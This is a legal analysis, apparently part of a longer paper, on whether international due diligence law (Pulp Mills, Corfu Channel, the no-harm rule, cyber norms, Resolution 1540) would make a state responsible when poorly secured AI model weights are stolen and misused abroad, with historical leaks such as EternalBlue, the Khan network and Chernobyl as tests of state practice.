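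The treaty sets a timetable for any project that might affect the river. The state planning the project must first inform CARU, which has 30 days to judge whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other state. If CARU thinks it might, or cannot decide, the planning state must notify the other state, which then has 180 days to respond. If the other state objects, the two have another 180 days to negotiate.

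In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had ignored the timetable for notifying and negotiating with Argentina. Uruguay gave both mills initial environmental approval before informing CARU, the two countries' joint river commission. It sent Argentina the impact assessments only after that approval, and it let construction begin before negotiations had ended. Uruguay argued that the companies had told CARU about their plans, but the Court held that this could not replace information from the state. By 13 votes to 1, the Court held that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties and that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy.

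Argentina lost on pollution by 11 votes to 3. It had argued that the treaty imposed an obligation of result, so that harmful pollution would itself be a breach, and that Uruguay should have to prove the mill safe. The Court rejected both arguments. It considered a large body of scientific data and found no conclusive evidence that the mill had harmed the river or that Uruguay had been careless. On one day in January 2008, chlorinated compounds in the waste water measured 13 milligrams per litre, when the limit was 6. The Court would not find a breach without convincing evidence that this was more than an isolated episode. A claimant who could show only that A's inspectors missed one fault in a firm's security would probably fail in the same way.

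C's lawyers would rely mainly on three paragraphs of the judgment. In paragraph 187, the Court classified a duty to adopt and enforce regulatory measures as an obligation of conduct. Under paragraph 197, such a duty requires a state to pass appropriate rules, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them. A state is therefore responsible if it fails to take all appropriate measures to enforce its rules against a private company. This is almost exactly C's complaint about A, but it helps C only if A owed C such a duty.

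In paragraph 204 of Pulp Mills, the Court held that an environmental impact assessment may now be required by general international law where a proposed industrial activity might do significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. A state that skipped the assessment would not have exercised due diligence. General international law does not prescribe what the assessment must contain, so each state decides that for itself in light of the project's size and likely effects. The assessment must come before the project starts, and monitoring must continue once the project is running. Uruguay accepted that it had to carry out an assessment, and the parties disagreed only about what the assessment should have covered.

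Much of this law came from the treaty. In paragraphs 187 and 197, the International Court of Justice interpreted articles that bind only Argentina and Uruguay, so C could use these paragraphs to illustrate what diligence involves but not to prove that A owed it any. The passages on general law are more useful to C. They include paragraph 204 and paragraph 101, where the Court traced the customary principle of prevention back to *Corfu Channel*. Albania's duty in that case was not to knowingly allow certain uses of its territory. In 2010 the Court described a state's duty as using all the means at its disposal to prevent significant damage to another state's environment. This duty is much more active and would cover the badly guarded server if it applied. But *Corfu Channel* referred to the rights of other states in general, while the 2010 wording covers only the environment, and C's hospitals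 suffered no environmental damage.

The Court also repeated an earlier observation that vigilance and prevention matter in environmental protection because the damage is often irreversible and reparation is limited. This reasoning is stronger for weights, since a polluted river may at least recover. If a court extended the duty of prior assessment to weights, it would most naturally require an assessment before a firm trains a highly capable model, or before the firm gives complete copies to customers and partners. The assessment would cover who might steal the weights, what they could do with them, and whether the planned security was adequate. C could then complain that A had never required an assessment, without showing exactly how the thieves got in. If A also had its own duty to inform other states, it could not rely on developers' published risk reports to meet that duty.

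C would find it harder to obtain evidence than Argentina did. The Court expected Uruguay to cooperate by producing relevant evidence in its possession, but did not think it unfair to leave the burden of proof with Argentina, which had studied the river itself and had access to Uruguay's monitoring reports. A neighbouring state cannot test a developer's security the way Argentina could test the river. C could argue that its position was closer to the United Kingdom's in 1946, and ask for the freer use of inference that the Court allowed in *Corfu Channel*.

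In *Pulp Mills*, the Court could also rely on a framework for the shared river that has no counterpart for weights. CARU had set water quality standards, Uruguay had set limits for the mill's waste, and both parties accepted a European reference document as the industry standard for the mill's technology. The Court could therefore compare the measurements with agreed numbers. RAND's security levels might one day serve a similar purpose, but no treaty has adopted them, so a court would have to decide for itself how secure A should have required the server to be.

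It would also have to decide whom A should have consulted. Uruguay had one neighbour across the river and could send it full technical studies without making the mill any more dangerous. Stolen weights could harm people in almost any country, so A might have to notify every government, including B's. A detailed account of how the firm protected its weights would be very useful to anyone planning to steal them, so A could reasonably withhold it and tell other states only what the model could do and that an assessment had taken place.

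## Testing whether the duty covers leaked software

State A could accept the courts' rulings on mines, smelters and pulp mills but deny that they apply to a file. It could argue that due diligence is not a duty in its own right, that a copied file has no physical consequences, that the misuse happens in other countries, and that many states accept at most a duty to stop attacks they know about. None of these objections defeats State C's whole claim, but together they make the complaint about the badly guarded server hard to win.

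### A duty, or only a standard of care

In domestic law, a claimant who proves carelessness still loses a negligence case unless the defendant owed them a duty of care. A would argue that international law works the same way. Due diligence would then only measure how well a state performed some other duty, and C would still have to identify that duty.

Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, largely accept this. They treat due diligence as a standard of behaviour that several existing duties share, and they think the argument over whether a separate rule of "cyber due diligence" exists misses the point. In their view, a "patchwork" of duties to prevent, stop and redress harm already applies online. It includes duties under the laws of war, which would not help C against a gang that attacks hospitals in peacetime. On their reading, the rest of the patchwork works as follows:

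| Duty | Harm it covers | When the state must act | When the state is in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corfu Channel* duty | Acts contrary to other states' rights | Once it knows, or should know, of a serious risk | When the harmful act happens |
| No-harm rule | Significant harm across a border, even from lawful activities | Once it knows, or should know, of the risk, including a small risk of disaster | When it fails to compensate the victim |
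| Human rights duties | Harm to the rights of people within its jurisdiction | Once it can reasonably foresee a threat, which it must actively look for | When it fails to take reasonable measures, even if no harm follows |

C would derive the no-harm rule from *Trail Smelter* and *Pulp Mills*. Coco and de Souza Dias think a state breaches this rule only by failing to pay for the damage. That is hard to reconcile with *Pulp Mills*, where the International Court of Justice asked whether Uruguay had been careless, not whether it had refused to compensate Argentina. If the Court's approach is right, C can claim that poor supervision is itself a breach.

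To show that these duties apply to digital technology, Coco and de Souza Dias argue that general international law governs every kind of state activity unless states make an exception, and that states have made none for cyberspace. This is a strong argument for the *Corfu Channel* duty, which the Court stated in general terms. It is weaker for the no-harm rule, because it assumes the rule is general without showing that it is. A could argue that the rule has only ever covered environmental damage, so no exception for software is needed.

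### What governments have said about cyberspace

In 2015, a UN group of governmental experts agreed that a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory to commit internationally wrongful acts by digital means. Diplomats call this norm 13(c), after its paragraph in the group's report. The General Assembly adopted the report by consensus, but the experts described the norm as voluntary and non-binding.

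The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) treats a binding rule of this kind as already part of customary international law. Its Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them.

Governments disagree too. By 2021, Coco and de Souza Dias could list 15 that had endorsed some version of the duty:

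- In Europe: Austria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France and the Netherlands.
- In Asia and the Pacific: Australia, Japan and South Korea.
- In Latin America and the Caribbean: Chile, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana and Peru.

The Netherlands took the strongest position, calling due diligence an obligation in its own right, though it acknowledged that not all countries agreed. Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom rejected or questioned a binding rule. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an online guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, also lists Canada among the states that consider due diligence a voluntary norm, although the guide itself treats the duty as binding. In 2011 the United States called cybersecurity due diligence an emerging norm, which suggests that it did not yet regard the duty as law.

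Coco and de Souza Dias conclude that the supportive statements overshadow the sceptical ones, which seems too confident. In 2020 the European Union also called on every country to exercise due diligence against attackers on its territory, and 12 other states backed it. Even counting all of these governments, fewer than 50 of the UN's 193 members had spoken in favour by 2021. Custom also depends on what states do. Coco and de Souza Dias cite cybercrime laws, threat monitoring and security alerts as practice, but states have good reasons to adopt these measures for their own protection, so the measures are weak evidence that states feel bound to protect others.

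Some of the reluctance is about policy. States may fear that a binding rule would be expensive to follow. The legal scholars Eric Jensen and Sean Watts have warned that it could also lead to more countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful measures that an injured state may take to make a wrongdoer comply. A government that expects frequent accusations has little reason to agree to such a rule.

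More recent talks have not settled the matter. Digital Watch, a news service on digital policy, reports that the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed by how little a UN cyber working group's draft text reflected their discussions of due diligence. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), still lists due diligence's legal status as an open question, along with what conduct is expected, what knowledge is required and what level of harm is needed.

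C's chances therefore depend partly on which state the weights leaked from. France has accepted a binding duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyber operations, so it could hardly deny that duty after a leak from a French developer. The United Kingdom could point to its published doubts about the duty. It might even argue that it was a persistent objector, a state that is not bound by a new customary rule because it consistently opposed the rule while it was forming.

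### The International Law Commission's unfinished project

The International Law Commission took up the topic of due diligence in May 2025 and appointed one of its members, Penelope Ridings, as special rapporteur to prepare its reports. In *La diligence due en droit international*, Ridings (2024) had already traced the idea to nineteenth-century disputes about neutrality and the protection of foreigners. That history helps C a little, because it shows that states owed each other diligence long before anyone applied the idea to pollution.

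Ridings's first report, UN document A/CN.4/792 of March 2026, is mainly a survey. According to *Due diligence in international law*, the International Law Commission's online guide to the project, the report covers the history of the concept, the Commission's earlier work, the questions to examine and the possible form of the outcome. UNIDIR says that Ridings acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is uncertain and proposes to identify elements common to different fields, potentially including cyberspace.

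The Commission debated the report from 29 June to 7 July. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) agreed with Ridings that it was too early to decide whether due diligence is a primary obligation or part of the secondary rules on responsibility. He also urged caution about using environmental law as a template because, although it has the most detailed practice, some of its elements may not suit other fields. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had already tried to study due diligence across fields and, by his account, gave up because it lacked a workable method.

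Oyarzábal suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation, the prevention principle as its environmental version, and due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state had complied with that principle. This would help C because the no-harm rule would not be limited to the environment. But Oyarzábal places impact assessments within the environmental version, so C could lose its argument that A should have required an assessment before the firm trained or shared the model.

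These questions remain open. The International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that Ridings summed up the debate on 7 July. It does not mention the Commission sending any draft text to its drafting committee, as the Commission did for several other topics that session. On 28 July the Commission adopted a chapter on due diligence for its annual report. Governments discussed the Commission's work from 26 to 28 October in the Sixth Committee, the UN General Assembly's legal forum, according to the committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). The Commission took more than four decades to finish the Articles on State Responsibility, so a court may well have to rule on a leak before the due diligence project ends.

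### Harm without physical consequences

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) are the fullest account of what the no-harm rule requires. Article 3 requires the state of origin to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm in other countries, or at least to minimise the risk. Significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The articles cover a small chance of disaster as well as a large chance of lesser harm, which helps support a claim about a powerful model that might never leak.

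But Article 1 limits the articles to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". A working group of the International Law Commission had already included the phrase in an earlier draft. A would say that copying a file has no physical consequences in another country, and nothing happens there until someone decides to use the model.

The shutdown of C's hospitals would be physical enough, since ventilators might stop and patients might die, but the 2001 articles also require the harm to follow from the physical nature of the activity. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the danger that the stockpile will explode, but not the possibility that someone will later use the weapons in a war. Almost all the danger of model weights likewise lies in what people choose to do with them. A is therefore right on this point,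 and C should concede that the articles do not cover its case.

C's best reply is that the articles do not define the limits of customary law. The Commission adopted the physical test to keep the project manageable, mainly to avoid dealing with harm from states' economic and social policies. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that the underlying rule also covers non-physical harm, such as large financial losses or the disruption of private networks. They note that Robert Quentin-Baxter, an earlier special rapporteur on liability for lawful activities, wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to confine that topic to ecology.

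Some of their other evidence is less convincing. They treat the broad statement in *Trail Smelter* about "injurious acts" as the arbitrators' finding, but the arbitrators were quoting Professor Eagleton and then applied a rule about fumes. A 2011 recommendation by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, is more helpful to C. Its explanatory memorandum describes a standard of care under which states must take reasonable measures against significant cross-border disruption of the internet's infrastructure, so European governments could imagine the no-harm rule applying to digital harm. But the recommendation is not binding, and it concerns keeping the internet running rather than preventing the theft of dangerous files.

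C would find it easier to rely on the *Corfu Channel* duty, which does not require physical damage. Interference with a state's ability to run its public health policy could be contrary to that state's rights even if no equipment is damaged. But the duty depends on how someone used A's territory.

### Misuse in someone else's territory

If the gang ran the stolen model in state D, state A could again answer a claim based on *Corfu Channel* by arguing that nobody used A's territory against state C.

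This objection is strong against the *Corfu Channel* duty. As Coco and de Souza Dias describe it, the duty concerns harmful acts that start in a state's territory or pass through it. If the gang rented computers in A's data centres for the attack, A would have to act once it knew, or should have known, about the attack. But A would owe C that duty even if the weights had come from somewhere else. D has the same duty when the gang works from D, and C may find D easier to sue than A.

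The no-harm rule is more useful to C because it covers dangerous activity in one country that causes damage in another. C would argue that the dangerous activity was keeping a powerful model on a poorly secured server, which happened entirely in A. UNIDIR treats power over the source of the risk and awareness of the risk as the practical conditions for due diligence. Before the theft, A had power over the source because it could order the firm to improve its security. A's later loss of control is no defence to a complaint that it failed to act earlier.

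A would reply that leaked weights differ from a tiger because the risk also depends on independent people abroad, who can plan crimes. International law does sometimes require a state to prevent crimes by people it does not control. In *Bosnia Genocide*, the Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent killings across the border, although Serbia had not directed the killers. But Serbia had influence over them, and a treaty expressly required it to prevent genocide. A has no influence over an unknown gang, and no comparable treaty binds it.

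Oyarzábal asked the Commission to decide whether due diligence is basically about territory and neighbours or about how states should behave more generally. He noted that a 2025 resolution of the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, had discussed due diligence and sovereignty without mentioning territory or boundaries. He thought Ridings's first report had barely addressed the question. If the Commission chooses the broader view, where the gang ran the model will matter less.

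C's more immediate problem is that neither duty clearly covers its claim. The *Corfu Channel* duty covers digital harm but fits poorly with an attack launched from outside A's territory. The no-harm rule can cover such an attack, but whether it applies to digital harm is uncertain. A court would have to extend one of them to hold A responsible for the server.

### Stopping attacks or preventing them

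Even many supporters of a binding duty describe it narrowly. Rule 7 of the Tallinn Manual requires a state to take feasible measures to end harmful operations. The experts limited this rule to operations that are under way or, at most, imminent, and rejected a general duty to prevent future ones. Coco and de Souza Dias cite Canada, Ecuador and Estonia in support of a similar limit.

The UN's 2021 report on responsible state behaviour also interprets norm 13(c) narrowly. According to UNIDIR, the norm applies when a state is "aware or has been notified in good faith" that someone is carrying out an internationally wrongful act from or through its territory. The state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity, but need not monitor all activity on its networks.

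Under this narrow version, C could complain if it told A on Monday that the gang was using servers in A, and A did nothing all week. The duty should cover the gang's attack even if, as A could argue, only states can commit internationally wrongful acts. The 2021 report expressly mentions non-state actors, and the Tallinn experts included conduct that would have been unlawful if the host state had done it. A government that shut down another country's hospitals would very probably break international law. The duty might not cover copying the weights, since many states do not regard espionage as unlawful in itself.

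C's complaint about the server depends on a duty that begins earlier. The Tallinn experts rejected such a duty on practical grounds, saying that attacks are too frequent and too fast for states to prevent them all and that constant monitoring would threaten privacy. These are good reasons not to make a government inspect everyone's internet traffic, but they apply much less to inspecting a few firms that keep extremely valuable files on known machines. An inspector can check who has access to the weights without reading anyone's email.

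Coco and de Souza Dias reject the experts' limit for a different reason. They argue that a state must do what its capacity allows and cannot avoid its duties by lacking the institutions to perform them. Each state must therefore set up a minimum of laws and public bodies, which varies with its resources. They think this duty is probably an obligation of result, so trying hard would not be enough.

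C could argue that a wealthy state with leading AI developers falls below the minimum if it has no rules on securing weights. However, the practice that Coco and de Souza Dias cite for this minimum consists of laws against cybercrime and the misuse of technology. A almost certainly has a law against hacking, but such a law punishes the thief and does not require the firm to secure its weights. Coco and de Souza Dias also accept that the *Corfu Channel* duty does not require a state to search for threats, so even their generous reading may not cover a regulator who never asked how the firm stored its weights.

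### Human rights law and precaution

Human rights law looks more promising, because it already requires governments to regulate companies. A state must take reasonable measures to protect people within its jurisdiction from threats that private actors pose to their rights, including the right to life. It must look for information about those threats, and it can be in breach before anyone suffers harm. If a stolen model could help shut down hospitals, a government that never considered the risk may have breached this duty to its own population.

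The UN human rights office has applied this reasoning to AI. Its 2026 report to the Human Rights Council, described in CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, examines states' duties from a system's design and development to its sale and use. The office says states should use human rights due diligence to prevent and remedy risks, especially in high-risk public and military uses. The report can guide treaty interpretation, but it cannot create a binding rule on how firms store weights.

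C's patients are a harder case because they live outside A. Human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's jurisdiction, which usually means people on its territory or under its physical control. Several human rights bodies would extend a state's duties to people abroad when it is reasonably foreseeable that a company based in the state will affect their rights. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, has also suggested that a state's control over a person's enjoyment of a right can be enough to establish jurisdiction.

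These views remain contested, especially for duties to protect people from harm by others. They also fit C's case imperfectly, because the gang harmed the patients, while the company in A only failed to stop the gang from getting a tool. The United States, which may have the most weights to protect, would resist the argument because it has long maintained that the civil and political rights treaty does not apply outside its territory.

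The International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change gives C some further support. In *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states*, Subedi (2025) considers that the Court clearly connected human rights with due diligence and appears to have turned due diligence from a relatively soft principle into a powerful standard. C could point out that climate change harms people far from the country that produced the emissions, so a state's duty need not stop at its neighbours. But the opinion concerned greenhouse gases, whose harm does not depend on a theft. It supports a demanding standard where a duty already exists, but does not show that states have such a duty for software.

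Precaution has the same limit. Under its best-known form, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The idea suits leaked weights, because the damage may be permanent and experts may disagree about how much a stolen model would help an attacker. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called precaution an integral part of the due diligence required of states that sponsor deep-sea mining. In *Pulp Mills*, however, Argentina argued that precaution required Uruguay to prove that the mill was safe, and the Court disagreed. If A owed C a duty to supervise the firm, precaution would stop A from waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, but C would first have to establish that duty on other grounds.

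## Checking how states treated earlier leaks of dangerous technology

If the existing duties do not clearly cover the badly guarded server, C could try to show that states have come to accept a wider duty. Its lawyers would look for cases in which one state lost control of something dangerous and another state held it responsible. They would find several serious losses of control but almost no claims between states.

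### The National Security Agency's hacking tools

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows to take over computers without their users doing anything. The public still doesn't know how the group got the tools. Hackers may have stolen them, an insider may have passed them on, or an operator may have left them on an exposed machine.

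Within a month, attackers had built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that spread by itself, encrypted files and demanded payment. According to DW's *Putin* (2017), WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 150 countries, including machines in hospitals, banks and factories. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and the British health department later estimated that it cost the health service £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion.

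NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, followed in June. In a statement quoted in Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018), the White House called it the "most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and put the damage in the billions of dollars. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time, later gave a figure of about $10 billion.

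Governments blamed the attackers. The United States attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Segal's *Cyber Week in Review* (2018) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Denmark as having publicly accused Russia over NotPetya. The first five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, so America's partners in it had little reason to embarrass the NSA.

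Vladimir Putin came closest to blaming the United States. Three days after WannaCry began, he told reporters that US intelligence was the original source of the virus, and cited Microsoft in support. But he also said that Russian institutions had suffered no significant damage (Daily Mirror, 2017), and he does not seem to have named any rule that the United States had broken. No state appears to have made a legal claim against the United States over either attack.

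A commentary in The Wire argued that the leak put the United States in violation of two UN norms, one on preventing the spread of malicious digital tools and one on sharing remedies for software flaws, but that such norms were far too weak to hold it responsible. Both norms come from the same voluntary 2015 list as norm 13(c). The norm on malicious tools fits leaked weights better than 13(c) because it covers the spread of the tool as well as the attack. But A could reply that a general-purpose model, which most people use lawfully, is not a malicious tool.

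CCDCOE's *Scenario 07* analyses an invented case very like this one, in which a state loses its hacking tools and another state's military uses them for ransomware. It concludes that a breach by the first state would be difficult to establish, because the leak is a remote cause of the damage, the state no longer had sole control of the tools when others used them, and no unqualified rule forbids states from transferring such tools. It does count the state's failure to tell software companies about the flaws against it. The United States could have answered that point, since Microsoft released a fix for the flaw EternalBlue exploited a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool, reportedly after a warning from the NSA.

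The lack of claims is discouraging for C. The NSA is a state organ, so its leak would have been easier to attribute to the United States than a leak from a private firm's server.

### Khan's centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's main laboratory for enriching uranium, a process that uses fast-spinning centrifuges to make reactor fuel or bomb material. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he and his suppliers marketed centrifuge designs, centrifuges, whole enrichment plants and a nuclear weapon design to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In a thesis quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Christopher Clary called this "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever".

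Khan had himself obtained centrifuge designs as an insider, while working in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. He took the technology home to Pakistan. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction on procedural grounds. His time at the subcontractor resembles C's case more closely than anything he did later, because the secrets came from a company that a government was supposed to supervise. India had the most obvious reason to complain, yet neither it nor any other state appears to have brought a claim against the Netherlands.

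The later sales from Pakistan raise the question of whether Khan's actions can be attributed to the state. Khan apologised on Pakistani television in February 2004 and took full responsibility, according to The Dispatch (2021), and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. How much the state had approved remains disputed. Open Magazine's *The Paradoxical State* argues that the state arranged a 1994 exchange of nuclear for missile technology with North Korea, but that Khan acted on his own in later dealings with North Korea and in sales to Libya. Even if Khan acted without permission, Pakistan could still have been responsible, because under Article 7 a state can be responsible for an official who exceeds his authority.

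A claimant would have had more trouble finding a duty that Pakistan had broken. Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) described Khan's conduct as "by and large, not illegal", since no international criminal law prohibited spreading nuclear weapons. That judgement concerned Khan's personal guilt, but a claimant against Pakistan would have faced a similar gap. The harm was also hard to value. Nobody has used a weapon built with Khan's help, so other states mainly suffered an increase in danger.

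No state appears to have brought a claim against Pakistan over the Khan network. The United States cut off aid in 1979, but because of Pakistan's own nuclear programme. In June 2004, four months after Khan's confession, it designated Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally". In 2009 it sanctioned 13 people and three companies linked to the network, but not the Pakistani state. ORF America's *The collective complicity for AQ Khan* attributes many years of American restraint to Pakistan's usefulness during the Afghan war of the 1980s and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

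### Resolution 1540

The broadest legal response came from the UN Security Council, which adopted resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* links it to the 2001 attacks and the exposure of Khan's network. The network cannot fully explain the resolution, because President George W. Bush had called for such a resolution in 2003 and a draft was circulating among the Council's permanent members that December, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that the resolution binds every UN member and that the Council acted faster than treaty negotiators usually do.

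The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) imposes almost exactly the duty that C needs, but for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery and related materials. Every state must take effective measures to "account for and secure" these items wherever anyone makes, uses, stores or transports them. States must also protect them physically, police their borders and control exports. A state that allowed a private firm to keep a dangerous pathogen in an unlocked room could breach the resolution even if nobody stole the pathogen.

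C might argue that the resolution covers weights because its definition of "related materials" includes technology on a national control list that someone could use to design or produce one of the three kinds of weapon. C could base this argument on the text if A had put the weights of its most capable models on its export control list and the leaked model could help to design a biological weapon. The argument would still be bold, since the drafters had ordinary weapons technology in mind and the gang shut down hospitals by hacking them. It would be much stronger if the gang had used the model to make a pathogen.

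The debate at the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) offers better support for A. France said that the resolution filled a gap in the existing regime. Pakistan, which voted in favour, said the sponsors had assured it that the text addressed "a gap in international law". It also welcomed the word "henceforth" in the preamble, which it read as limiting the resolution to future events. It refused in advance to accept inspections of its nuclear sites. A would argue that there could have been no gap if states already had a general duty to guard dangerous technology.

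A has the better argument on this point. C could answer that the speakers meant a gap in the rules on terrorists and smugglers, and that states often write down duties they already have. But the preamble traces existing duties of this kind to treaties "to which they are parties" and other commitments, and does not mention a general customary duty.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk and fallout from Chernobyl

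In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role in 1992, and in 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. The exact cause is less certain. Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons scientist, wrote that staff had removed a clogged filter and not replaced it, but he did not witness this.

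In 1980 the United States questioned the Soviet Union about the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, under the treaty that bans biological weapons. It complained that the Soviet Union might be keeping forbidden weapons, not that it had stored them carelessly. No state took the matter to the Security Council, as the treaty allowed. All the known victims were in the Soviet Union, so no other state had losses to claim for, and the episode is poor evidence for or against a duty to protect people abroad.

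Chernobyl is a much better test, because a state-run plant spread measurable contamination across borders. Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident* describes a massive loss of coolant on 26 April 1986 in a type of graphite reactor that countries outside the Soviet Union had largely abandoned. Experts had worried about such reactors before the accident, so a claimant could have argued that the danger was foreseeable. It could also have complained about the lack of warning. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* reports that the first international sign of the accident was contamination detected in Sweden.

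Soon after the accident, lawyers in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* compared it with the precedents that C would use: *Corfu Channel*, *Trail Smelter* and the Soviet satellite that scattered debris over Canada. They saw crucial differences and thought other countries had little chance of recovering their losses. In the satellite case, Canada could invoke a treaty on liability for damage caused by space objects.

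After the Chernobyl accident, the United Kingdom formally reserved its right to claim compensation from the Soviet Union, but neither it nor any other state pursued a claim. The British and West German governments compensated their own farmers. Within five months, states had adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2006), the accident had a decisive influence on nuclear law. The notification convention directly addressed the Soviet Union's failure to warn other states promptly, but it covered only future accidents and only those involving radiation.

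### The COVID-19 lawsuits

The origin of COVID-19 is disputed, so the pandemic is not an established example of a laboratory leak. In *Missouri v. People's Republic of China* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri recorded that American agencies disagreed. The FBI and the Department of Energy thought a laboratory accident was likely, while the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence pointed to infection from an animal. China rejects the laboratory theory.

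The best-known claims came from American states, which are not states under international law. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) counts almost 30 lawsuits in US courts. Missouri filed one of the first in April 2020, alleging that negligence had let the Covid virus escape from the Wuhan Institute of Virology and that China had then hidden the danger. Dodge notes in *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* that Missouri based its original claims on its own tort law, the domestic law on compensation for wrongful harm.

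In *Missouri v. People's Republic of China* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit threw out the claims about the COVID-19 virus's escape, its spread and the alleged cover-up. Foreign states are generally immune from suit in American courts. One exception covers wrongful acts but not policy choices, and the court treated everything Missouri complained about as a policy choice. Another covers commercial activity with a "direct effect" in the United States. The court found the effects too remote, because infected people first had to travel and governments then had to order closures. The court was applying an American statute, so its ruling does not settle what international law requires. It also did not decide whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory.

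Only the claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment survived. In March 2025 the district court awarded Missouri about $24.5 billion on that claim. The court accepted the state's evidence, which went unchallenged because no defendant had appeared. American competition law allows triple damages, so the award is three times the tax revenue that Missouri's expert estimated the state would lose between 2020 and 2051. Mississippi won a similar judgment for more than $25 billion that November. Neither award is for a leak. The states are also unlikely to collect, because China's property in the United States is almost certainly immune from seizure, according to Transnational Litigation Blog.

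Wong (2026), in the *Chiang Rai Times*, reports that Hubei province has since hired American lawyers to contest the judgment. A Wuhan court has also accepted a defamation case that the city government, the virology institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences brought against Missouri and its attorneys general. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026), the plaintiffs want an apology and reportedly about $53 billion.

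No national government appears to have brought an international claim against China over the pandemic. Governments instead negotiated a Pandemic Agreement on preventing and responding to future outbreaks, which World Health Organization members adopted in May 2025.

### What the missing claims prove

A would say that states do not bring claims over failed custody because they do not believe that international law requires careful custody. The absence of claims cannot prove this by itself. In the *Lotus* case (1927), France argued that states had no right to prosecute foreign sailors for collisions at sea, because they rarely did so. The Permanent Court of International Justice replied that such restraint would prove a rule only if the states had felt legally obliged to hold back. In its 2018 conclusions on identifying custom, the International Law Commission similarly said that a failure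 to react may show what states accept as law, but only if they were able to react and the circumstances called for it.

Other reasons explain much of the restraint. The United States needed Pakistan, and the NSA's partners relied on the agency. Proof was also often missing. The Soviet Union denied the truth about Sverdlovsk for more than a decade, and nobody has publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools.

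Fear of precedent probably mattered as well. A government with its own reactors, laboratories or hackers may one day face the same argument itself. Letters Blogatory's *The Chinese lawsuit against Missouri* makes a related point about domestic courts, where states grant one another immunity partly because they expect the same in return. The United Kingdom, Sweden and West Germany all ran nuclear plants in 1986. But Austria had none in operation, received heavy fallout from Chernobyl and still made no claim. If fear of precedent were the main reason states held back, we would expect claims over leaked weights to be more common, because very few countries have frontier developers.

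Doubt about the law must therefore explain some of the silence. Canada pursued the Soviet Union over a satellite under a liability treaty, but Chernobyl's neighbours had no such treaty with Moscow and made no claim. However, Britain reserved its rights in 1986, which makes sense only if its lawyers thought a claim was at least arguable.

This uncertainty hurts C more than A, because C has to prove any new customary duty it relies on. A tribunal would probably find that states have not yet accepted a general duty to keep dangerous technology secure. The treaties and the resolution do not establish one, since each covers a particular danger. C would do better to rely on the *Corfu Channel* duty, which does not require new state practice for each new technology.

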